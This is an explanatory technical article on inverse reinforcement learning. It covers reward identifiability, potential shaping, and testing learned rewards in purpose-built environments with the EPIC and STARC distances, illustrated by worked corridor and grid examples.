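# Inverse reinforcement learning and what purpose-built test environments show about the limits of reward learning

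## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why test it in specially built environments?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches behaviour, such as the routes drivers take across a city, and looks for a reward function that the drivers could be trying to maximise. A reward function gives a numerical score to situations and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can.

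Control theorists and economists worked on similar problems earlier. Rudolf Kalman studied an inverse problem of control for linear systems in 1964, and economists have estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the economists' work with the machine-learning work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version of the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it its standard mathematical form in 2000.

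Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing for tasks where nobody can write a rule for scoring performance. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is not. AI safety researchers had a larger version of this problem in mind, since a designer cannot list in advance everything that the users of a capable system care about. If a machine could infer those preferences by watching people, designers would not have to list them.

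### The terms, on a small grid

A 5 × 5 grid is enough to introduce the basic terms. Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on one, and Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* offers a public re-implementation. An agent starts in the lower-left square and can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead.

The squares are the states and the moves are the actions. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action, including the 30% chance of a slip. States, actions and dynamics together make up the environment. A separate reward function defines the goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each state and action. Here the upper-right square has reward 1 and every other square has 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

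The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Suppose γ is 0.9, moves never slip, and the episode ends in the upper-right corner. The shortest route takes eight moves and has a return of 0.9⁸, about 0.43. A route with two wasted moves has a return of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. In the starting square, a step to the right has a Q of 0.43. Bumping into the left-hand wall wastes one move and has a Q of 0.39.

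### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the reverse problem of finding the reward function from optimal behaviour. The observer knows the environment, including its dynamics, and sees the behaviour either as a complete policy or as a finite set of observed paths. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the task as inferring a reward R from a policy that was computed from R. This description assumes that a true reward produced the behaviour, but we can't directly observe such a reward in humans.

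For a finite environment the two authors derived an exact test of whether a reward fits, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces. Label the observed action in every state as action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some alternative a, I the identity matrix and R the list of rewards by state. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

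(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the return from each state if the agent keeps to the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that the observed action lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to. These requirements are linear inequalities in R, so standard linear programming can solve them quickly. But many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the best action beat the next best by as wide a margin as possible and that are nonzero in few states.

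### The main families of methods

Later methods differ in how they make that choice and in the rule they use to connect rewards with behaviour. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists optimality, Boltzmann-rationality and the maximisation of causal entropy as the most common rules.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as a car's speed or whether it is on the pavement. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, meaning the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average. Two policies with equal counts have equal returns whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's counts does as well as the demonstrator,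 as measured by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. If the match is imperfect and the vector of weights has length at most 1, the loss in return cannot exceed the distance between the two sets of counts. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward, even though it comes close to the demonstrator's performance. Good performance in the original setting is thus weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

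Maximum-entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allow for inconsistent demonstrators. They model the probability of a path as proportional to exp(return). If one route has a return of 2 and another a return of 1, the demonstrator takes the better one about 2.7 times as often. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. In the fitting procedure that Rawat and Rust describe, the algorithm uses the current weights to work backwards to the policy, then forwards to the feature counts that the policy would produce. It raises the weights of features that the demonstrator collected more of than the policy would, lowers the weights of those the demonstrator collected less of, and repeats this until the counts agree. The path formula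 is sound when actions fully determine outcomes. When chance also affects outcomes, the formula treats lucky ones as if the demonstrator could choose them, which biases the model towards risk. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

Bayesian methods give a probability to every candidate reward instead of picking one. Ramachandran and Amir began in 2007 with a prior distribution over reward functions and updated it by how well each reward explains the observed actions. For this they needed the probability of an action given a reward, and they took the demonstrator to be Boltzmann-rational:

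P(a|s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s,a)).

The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the optimal one. In the starting square of the grid, with β = 10, the agent steps right only about one and a half times as often as it bumps into the left-hand wall. With β = 100, it steps right about 74 times as often. Rawat and Rust point out that the model calculates Q as if the agent will choose perfectly from the next step on, although the same model assumes it will keep making mistakes. Maximum causal entropy takes the later randomness into account.

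Adversarial methods do not need a known table of dynamics and can handle very large state spaces. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon (2016), a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the learner's, while the learner's policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. The classifier's output works as a reward during training, but it describes a goal poorly. An optimal classifier outputs the demonstrator's share of all visits to a given state and action. That share depends on the dynamics, and once the learner matches the demonstrator, it is one half everywhere and no longer ranks any state or action above another. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues (2018), splits the learned score into g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state. The function h is meant to absorb how promising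 a state is to continue from, and g is kept as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Outside those conditions, according to Rawat and Rust, the split is only approximate.

A reward can also be learned from preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and the algorithm fits a reward that makes those answers likely. The usual formula sets the probability of preferring stretch A to stretch B to exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R(A) is the sum of inferred rewards along A. This is the maximum-entropy formula applied to a judgement between two stretches. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 version, a policy trains on the current reward estimate, and its behaviour supplies the next pairs to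 compare. The method is attractive because people can judge behaviour they cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip.

### Why infer a reward when one could copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning learns a policy without inferring a reward. It treats the demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and fits the policy to them by supervised learning, much as one trains a program to label photographs. Its advantage is that it needs no theory of why the demonstrator acts as they do, while every method above can fail if its theory is wrong.

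Copying a demonstrator's actions is less reliable in states the demonstrator never visited. A small error takes the learner slightly off the demonstrated path, where the copied policy is more likely to make further errors that take it further off. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe remedies, chiefly asking the expert what to do in the states the learner actually reaches. This works, but the expert has to stay available. The textbook also gives the standard argument for inferring a reward instead. Suppose a robot has to cross a city quickly and sees some example routes. If it copies the turns, it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never crossed. If it infers that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no example.

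Suppose every demonstration in the grid goes along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side, and somebody then builds a wall across the right-hand side. An agent that copies the demonstrations will walk into the wall, but one that has the reward, 1 for the upper-right corner, can find another route. The wall changes which actions reach the goal but not the goal itself, which is why Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward can also transfer between different bodies, such as from a human arm to a robot arm that may be unable to copy the human's movements.

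Economists use the same reasoning. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, which makes it hard to predict the effect of a cut from past changes. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated what the same owners would do under other tax rates.

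This argument is about the true reward, and it applies to an inferred reward only if that reward is correct. A perfect fit to the demonstrations does not prove that it is, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Planting a reward

With human data, it is very hard to settle whether an inferred reward is the one people were pursuing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for recommending routes, but it cannot show that the travellers were pursuing that reward, because there is no independent record of what they were pursuing.

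In a purpose-built test, the experimenter chooses an environment and writes a reward function for it. A program computes a policy from that reward and follows it to produce demonstrations. The learning algorithm receives the demonstrations, and the environment's dynamics if the method needs them, but not the reward. The experimenter then compares the inferred reward with the original, either directly or through the behaviour it leads to. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *DERAIL*, a suite of small diagnostic tasks. In tasks with a finite number of states, they computed the best policy exactly and used it as the demonstrator. For the algorithm that learns from comparisons, they used the original reward to determine which of two stretches of behaviour was better.

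Because the experimenter controls every part of the environment, they can trace a failure to its cause. If more demonstrations fix it, there was too little data. If a second implementation of the same method succeeds on the same data, the fault was in the first one's code. If the planted reward and a rival both predict exactly the observed behaviour, no algorithm could have told them apart from those demonstrations, and only a different kind of observation would help. The experimenter can also make the demonstrator follow a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes, and measure how much worse the algorithm performs. This test matters because people follow none of the standard rules exactly, as Skalse and Abate stress. An algorithm looks better than it is when the demonstrator follows its assumed rule, so success under that condition is only a minimum requirement.

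Ordinary benchmarks allow much less of this, even though the experimenter knows their reward too. Many come from reinforcement learning, and simulated running robots are especially common. The reward in these tasks is mostly forward speed. Coordinating the legs is much harder than discovering the goal, so almost any inferred reward that rises with forward motion will train a good runner. The usual test then runs the robot in the simulator that produced the demonstrations, with the same body and floor. Behavioural cloning can pass this test without inferring any reward, and so can a learner whose inferred reward would fail if the floor tilted or a leg broke.

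Some scores are also misleading because of how episodes end. In several running tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a learned reward that happens to be positive everywhere will train the robot to stay upright as long as possible. The robot will then look competent even if the reward contains nothing about running. Freire and colleagues warn that this bias produces spuriously high scores wherever it agrees with the task. They still intend their small tasks to complement the realistic ones rather than replace them, because a method that handles a few states may fail on camera images or a robot with many joints.

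## Why can different goals produce the same behaviour?

Suppose a learner has a perfect algorithm, is given the dynamics and the rule by which the demonstrator chooses, and can observe the demonstrator for unlimited time. Any uncertainty that remains about the reward is there because the behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to resolve it.

### Three cells in a row

Cells A, B and C lie in a row. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and it collects the reward of the cell it ends up in. Moves never fail, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under reward 1, C is worth 1 and the other cells are worth 0. Under reward 2, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.

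An agent that stays in C collects 1 at every step, which after discounting adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving from B to C and staying there is worth 10 under both rewards. Staying in B forever is worth 0 under reward 1 and 0.5 × 10 = 5 under reward 2, so the agent moves to C under either reward. It also moves right from A and stays in C under both. Because the behaviour is the same in every cell, demonstrations cannot show which reward produced it, however many there are.

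Suppose someone now blocks the way from B to C, leaving only an eight-step detour through cells that give no reward. An agent that takes the detour collects nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step from the eighth, which is worth 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. Under reward 1 it takes the detour, because staying in B is worth 0. Under reward 2 it stays in B, because staying is worth 5. If the detour were seven steps long, it would be worth 5.31, and the agent would take it under both rewards.

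The two possible mistakes reduce true return by very different amounts. If the demonstrator pursued reward 2 but the learner inferred reward 1, the learner's agent takes the detour and loses 0.22. In the reverse case, the agent stays in B and loses all 4.78.

### The set of rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks out every reward for which an observed policy is optimal. Written for a policy π, it requires that for every action a,

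(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when starting from s. Multiplying by R weights each visit by its reward and gives the value of every state. Rawat and Rust reach the same expression by solving V = R + γP_πV, which says that a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The factor P_π − Pₐ compares where the observed action leads with where action a leads.

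*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. In each state, the observed action must maximise R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the condition only compares the expected values of the next states.

In the corridor, reward 2 gives values of 8.55 for A, 9.5 for B and 10 for C. From B, the observed move leads to C (10), while the alternatives lead to B (9.5) or A (8.55), so both differences are positive. Reward 1 gives values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and also passes.

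All the rewards that pass make up the feasible reward set. Suppose the learner knows that A is worth 0 and C is worth 1, and only B's reward, b, is unknown. The inequalities then allow any b between −9 and 1. If b were above 1, the agent would settle in B. If it were below −9, an agent in A would stay there rather than cross B. So an agent that walks to C may like B almost as much as C, or dislike it almost enough to stay in A.

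The all-zero reward is always in the set. If R is zero, the product is zero whatever the tables contain, and 0 ≥ 0 holds. Under this reward no action is better than any other, so every behaviour is optimal. A reward of the same constant c everywhere is also feasible, because every state then has the value c/(1 − γ) and all the differences are zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out another kind, which rewards the agent for taking the observed action and gives nothing for any other. If the reward is 1 each time, it fits any policy. Since the inequalities are linear, adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward.

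Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins selects one member of this set, but the behaviour gives no reason to choose it over the others. In the corridor, with A and C fixed as before, the total margin grows as b falls, so this preference alone would set b to its lowest permitted value. Their second preference, for rewards that are zero in most states, moves b back towards 0 if the designer gives it enough weight, so what the learner concludes about B depends on that weight.

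### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged in any environment. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extra terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. With a bounded potential and a discount factor below 1, the last positive term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If episodes end, the potential has to be 0 in the final state.) The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies from that state doesn't change.

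If B has a potential of 1 and the other two cells have 0, applying these potentials to reward 1 adds 0.9 for entering B, subtracts 0.1 for each further step spent there, and subtracts 1 for leaving. On the way from A to C, the gain and loss cancel because leaving happens one step after entering, so the discount reduces the loss to 0.9. Someone who read only the reward table would think that B mattered a great deal. The new reward also produces the same behaviour as reward 1 when the roadblock is in place. From B, the detour is now worth 3.78 and staying is worth −1, so the gap is still 4.78.

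Rewards 1 and 2 do not differ by potential shaping, which would change the return of every policy from B by the same amount. Replacing reward 1 with reward 2 adds 5 to the return from staying in B and nothing to the return from going to C. The two rewards produced the same behaviour only because the corridor was open, so they stopped doing so when it closed.

### What an inconsistent demonstrator reveals

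When a demonstrator sometimes takes a worse action, the frequency of that action shows how close the decision was. A demonstrator who always takes the best action doesn't provide this information. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. In B, moving to C has a Q-value of 10. Staying for one step and then moving on has a Q-value of 9 under reward 1 and 9.5 under reward 2. For every 100 moves to C, the demonstrator stays about 37 times under reward 1 and about 61 times under reward 2. With enough observations, a learner that knows β can tell the two rewards apart.

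Potential shaping remains invisible even then. It lowers the Q of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between actions. Cao and colleagues proved that nothing else remains hidden, given a certain model of the demonstrator. Their demonstrator is entropy-regularised, meaning that it maximises its return plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, so it prefers some variety. For such a demonstrator, π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with Q including the future bonuses. They showed that for any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

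f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′. The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. The policy fixes the first term and says nothing about v.

Cao and colleagues also give an intuition for the result by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so knowing the policy leaves n of the reward's numbers free. On a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, the reward has 100 unknowns and the policy gives 75 constraints, which leaves 25 free.

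Setting v to zero everywhere leaves f = λ log π(a|s). With λ = 1, an action that the demonstrator takes half the time gets a reward of −0.69, and one that it takes 1% of the time gets −4.6. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward as its starting point. Behavioural cloning is enough to compute it, and it fits the demonstrations as well as any reward can. But it scores each action by how often the demonstrator takes it in that state, regardless of where the action leads. If someone blocks the corridor, an agent with this reward will still favour the old move in B, although that move no longer takes it to C.

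The formula works for every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. So however a person behaves, some reward would make that behaviour optimal for an entropy-regularised agent. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person chooses in this way.

Economists found the same limit in their own models, and Magnac and Thesmar published the classic result in 2002. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two fields study the same model. In the economists' version, the agent receives a private random shock to the appeal of each action at each step, and it takes the action that is best once the shock is included. This agent does not value variety. But if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right-hand tail, and have matching scale and zero mean, its choice probabilities are exactly those of the entropy-regularised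 agent. Observers who see only states and actions therefore cannot tell whether an agent's choices vary because of random shocks or because it values variety.

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, often by setting "do nothing" to zero. Only one potential is then compatible with the data, so the reward is unique. It is the true reward if the reference action is really worth what the analyst assumes. If the analyst chose zero only by convention, the recovered reward depends on that choice and may not be the true one.

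Other assumptions can remove the ambiguity within a single environment. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that does not depend on the action can be recovered up to a constant. They also show that a deadline can help identify the reward if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the value of ending in each state. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so the change in its behaviour separates immediate rewards from later ones. In the corridor, an entropy-regularised agent that starts in A and has three steps would reveal its reward up to a constant if the learner could watch it many times. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks with deadlines in which the reward may vary over time. It shows that the reward is then determined only up to potential shaping and changes on transitions that never occur,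 even when states and actions are continuous.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) carried out this analysis for many kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treated a data source as a function that turns the true reward into everything a learner could observe with unlimited data. For each source, they asked which changes to the reward leave the observations unchanged.

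Another ambiguity arises when the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and the action. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one place and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for both. The policy depends only on the average, so demonstrations cannot show how the reward is divided between the outcomes.

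| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| The best policy, in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy, in every state | Potential shaping; how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards on transitions that cannot happen |
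| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards on transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Comparisons of gambles over complete episodes | The same potential shaping and unreachable rewards, plus the overall scale |

Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. This rules out the all-zero reward, because every action would be equally good and the demonstrator would sometimes take each one. It does not distinguish reward 1 from reward 2, because in every cell, both have the same single best action.

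The ambiguity grows if the learner sees only the paths of an optimal demonstrator. If we add a cell D to the left of A, demonstrators who pursue reward 1 and start in A never enter D. We can infer that D is worth at most 0.9 per step, since otherwise they would have gone there, but we can't infer a lower limit. D could be mildly unrewarding or disastrous. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would sometimes enter D. Its paths leave the same ambiguity as its full policy, including potential shaping, and the only addition is the rewards on transitions that the agent cannot reach.

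Noisy comparisons of short stretches determine far more about the reward, at least in theory. In the usual formula, the probability of preferring one stretch to another depends on the difference in their returns. If a person prefers a single step to an empty stretch 73% of the time, the step's reward must be 1, because exp(1)/(exp(1) + 1) is 0.73. Repeating this for every possible step would recover the entire reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. It also requires people to judge whether one isolated step is better than nothing, which is hard to make sense of for most tasks.

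A person who never makes a mistake reveals less, because their comparisons show only the order of the outcomes. Suppose episodes last one step and can end in three ways, worth 1, 2 and 2.5. The order would be the same if the values were 1, 2 and 10. Now suppose the agent has to choose between a certain 2 and an even chance of the worst or the best outcome. If the best outcome is worth 2.5, the gamble is worth 1.75 on average and the agent should refuse it. If the best outcome is worth 10, the gamble is worth 5.5 and the agent should accept it. Asking people to compare gambles would determine the relative sizes of the returns.

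### When the ambiguity is harmless

Learners rarely need the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result. For computing the best policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, the ambiguity is tolerable with most of the data sources they studied, including demonstrations from optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. It is not tolerable with error-free comparisons when outcomes are uncertain, as with the gamble above.

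Even in an unchanged environment, this guarantee holds only if training finds the best policy, and real training often does not. Suppose an agent in the open corridor trains on reward 2 and gets stuck in B. It earns 5 out of a possible 10 under reward 2, which looks like partial success, but nothing under reward 1. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

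Potential shaping does preserve that ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, in the entropy-regularised model, every reward that fits the observed policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. Even the habit reward, log π, can therefore rank policies correctly. The exact reward is needed to predict behaviour under new dynamics, change the discount factor or interpret the numbers as a description of what the person cares about.

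A learned reward function can mislead an agent after even a small change in dynamics. While the corridor is open, moving right from B always leads to C. The learned function may also assign a value to moving right from B and staying in B, but the demonstrations don't constrain that value. After the roadblock, the agent stays in B every time it tries to move right. If the value happens to be 1, pushing against the obstacle forever is worth 10, and the agent will prefer it to the detour. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever average reward we choose for the actions affected by a change in dynamics, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and gives that average in the new one.

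Their proof relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends, as well as where it starts and which action the agent takes. A designer who makes the reward depend only on the cell removes the stray entry, but this is not enough with an optimal demonstrator, because rewards 1 and 2 both depend only on the cell. Combining data sources can help if each one resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. In a fixed environment, however, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest collecting behaviour from several environments instead.

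## How can a tester tell whether a learned reward is right?

Reward 1 and reward 2 lead to the same behaviour in the corridor as long as the way from B to C stays open, so a tester who sets reward 1 and gets reward 2 back will notice nothing wrong. The tester can look for the error by scoring behaviour in the same environment, scoring it in a changed environment, or comparing the two reward functions directly.

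### Two tests of behaviour and a direct comparison

The usual test is to train a policy on the inferred reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place, then add up the true reward it collects. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can reject a correct reward, if the training algorithm does not find the best policy, or accept a wrong one. Reward 2, for example, passes in the open corridor, where its agent earns the full 10.

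The result also depends on which policy the tester scores. Adversarial methods such as AIRL train a policy alongside the reward, and scoring that policy takes less computation than training a new one. Gleave and colleagues tried both approaches in a simulated maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The policies from two versions of AIRL scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). But when the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the two finished rewards in the same maze, those policies scored −27 and −31. The rewards were probably reasonable for the moves that AIRL's own policies made, but not for the other moves a new policy tries while it learns.

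A transfer test changes the environment, retrains an agent on the inferred reward and measures true return again. The roadblock with an eight-step detour exposes the error in reward 2, because the agent trained on it stays in B, but a seven-step detour would not have exposed it. A transfer test reveals only errors that matter under the change the tester tried. Each further change requires another round of training, which can itself fail.

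Comparing the reward functions directly avoids training a policy, and it is the only one of these measures that can reveal an error before anyone has thought of an environment where it matters. However, the tester needs a true reward that a program can evaluate, which is rarely available outside purpose-built tests. Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers without one could compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. This is weaker evidence, because methods that learn from the same demonstrations also face the same ambiguities.

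### Why subtracting one reward from the other fails

The numerical difference between the two rewards, averaged over states or transitions, doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Suppose the learner returns reward 1 multiplied by 100. C is worth 100 instead of 1, a difference of 99, yet every policy keeps its rank. If the true reward is 0.01 in C and the learner returns −0.01, the difference is only 0.02, but the agent will avoid the one cell it should go to. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that, for rewards in general, a large difference can be harmless and a tiny one can reverse the order of all policies.

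Potential shaping also changes the numbers without affecting behaviour, so a useful distance has to ignore both scale and shaping.

### The EPIC distance, step by step

Gleave and colleagues designed such a distance and called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation starts by removing any shaping. For a move from s to s′ by action a, it replaces the reward with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

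S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. The added terms contain the average reward for leaving s′, the average for leaving s, and the average over all moves. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 raises the reward for entering s′ by γ but lowers the reward for every move out of s′ by 1. The added terms multiply the average reward for leaving s′ by γ, so this drop cancels the rise. The other terms cancel the effects of the potentials at s and at the random states.

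The next step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation does not change when all the numbers in one list are multiplied by the same positive factor, so this step removes the scale. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

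The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. Take the move from A to B, with all three cells equally likely in the random draws. Reward 1 gives 0 for this move, and the version with a potential of 1 in B gives 0.9. In the shaped version, the average reward is −0.37 for leaving B, 0.63 for leaving A and 0.30 overall. The adjusted reward is therefore 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.37) − 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.30 = −0.33. For reward 1 itself, all three averages are 0.33, and the adjusted reward is 0 + 0.30 − 0.33 − 0.30 = −0.33. The same happens for every other move, so the distance between the two versions is 0. (The averages include jumps from A to C, which are impossible in the corridor. Gleave and colleagues include such transitions on purpose, because another environment might allow them.)

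Reward 1 and reward 2 both depend only on the cell the agent enters. For such rewards, the adjustment only subtracts a constant, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the original numbers, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves. For A, B and C, reward 1 is 0, 0 and 1, and reward 2 is 0, 0.5 and 1. If the coverage distribution enters each cell equally often, the correlation is 0.866 and the distance is 0.26, a difference that did not show up in the open corridor.

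The distance between the same two rewards depends on the coverage distribution. If only 1% of the transitions enter B and the rest divide equally between A and C, the distance falls to 0.05. If none enter B, it is 0.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits regret, the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ),

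where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K is a number large enough that neither reward's best policy ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The theorem holds under any dynamics, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions these policies make there. For rewards 1 and 2, with equal coverage, it allows a regret of at least 72, although no policy in the corridor can earn more than 10. The bound becomes informative only when the distance is very small.

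### What STARC corrects

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms at every step, and the true reward is 1 in the right-hand room and 0 in the left-hand one. After each choice, a coin toss adds or subtracts 100, whichever room the agent is in. The learned reward includes the coin toss correctly but gives −1 for the right-hand room and 0 for the left. An agent trained on it chooses the left-hand room every time and gets none of the reward it could have controlled. Yet the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and their EPIC distance is only 0.005, because the coin toss accounts for nearly all the variation in both.

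EPIC's regret bound still holds in this case, but it is proportional to the size of the rewards, about 100 per step, although the agent can influence only 1 of that. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and they proved that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way. EPIC also removes shaping but not differences in how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes, even though these differences are just as harmless while the dynamics stay the same.

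Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances that removes both. One version picks any fixed policy π, such as choosing at random, and works out the value V that each state has under it. It then replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with the average, over the possible next states S′, of

R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

Using the values of V as a potential removes the shaping, and the averaging removes the coin toss. The last steps divide each adjusted reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the results. In the two rooms, the adjusted rewards are exact opposites, so the distance is as large as possible.

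A STARC distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, as a share of the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. These bounds apply to one particular environment, because STARC uses that environment's dynamics, which EPIC deliberately leaves out. They are therefore compatible with the observation by Gleave and colleagues that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, for example, regret is always zero. To know how a reward will perform after the dynamics change, a tester has to recalculate STARC with the new dynamics, or at least with samples from them.

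STARC also did better in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.78, as was that of DARD, an earlier distance by Wulfe and colleagues that also uses the dynamics. The comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation also depended on the formulas used for size and difference, and one combination reduced it to 0.05 for EPIC's adjustment.

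In a simulated robot arm, where states are continuous and the distance has to be estimated from samples, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a tester could not have taken 0.90 to mean "nearly correct".

### Low error on the data, high regret after training

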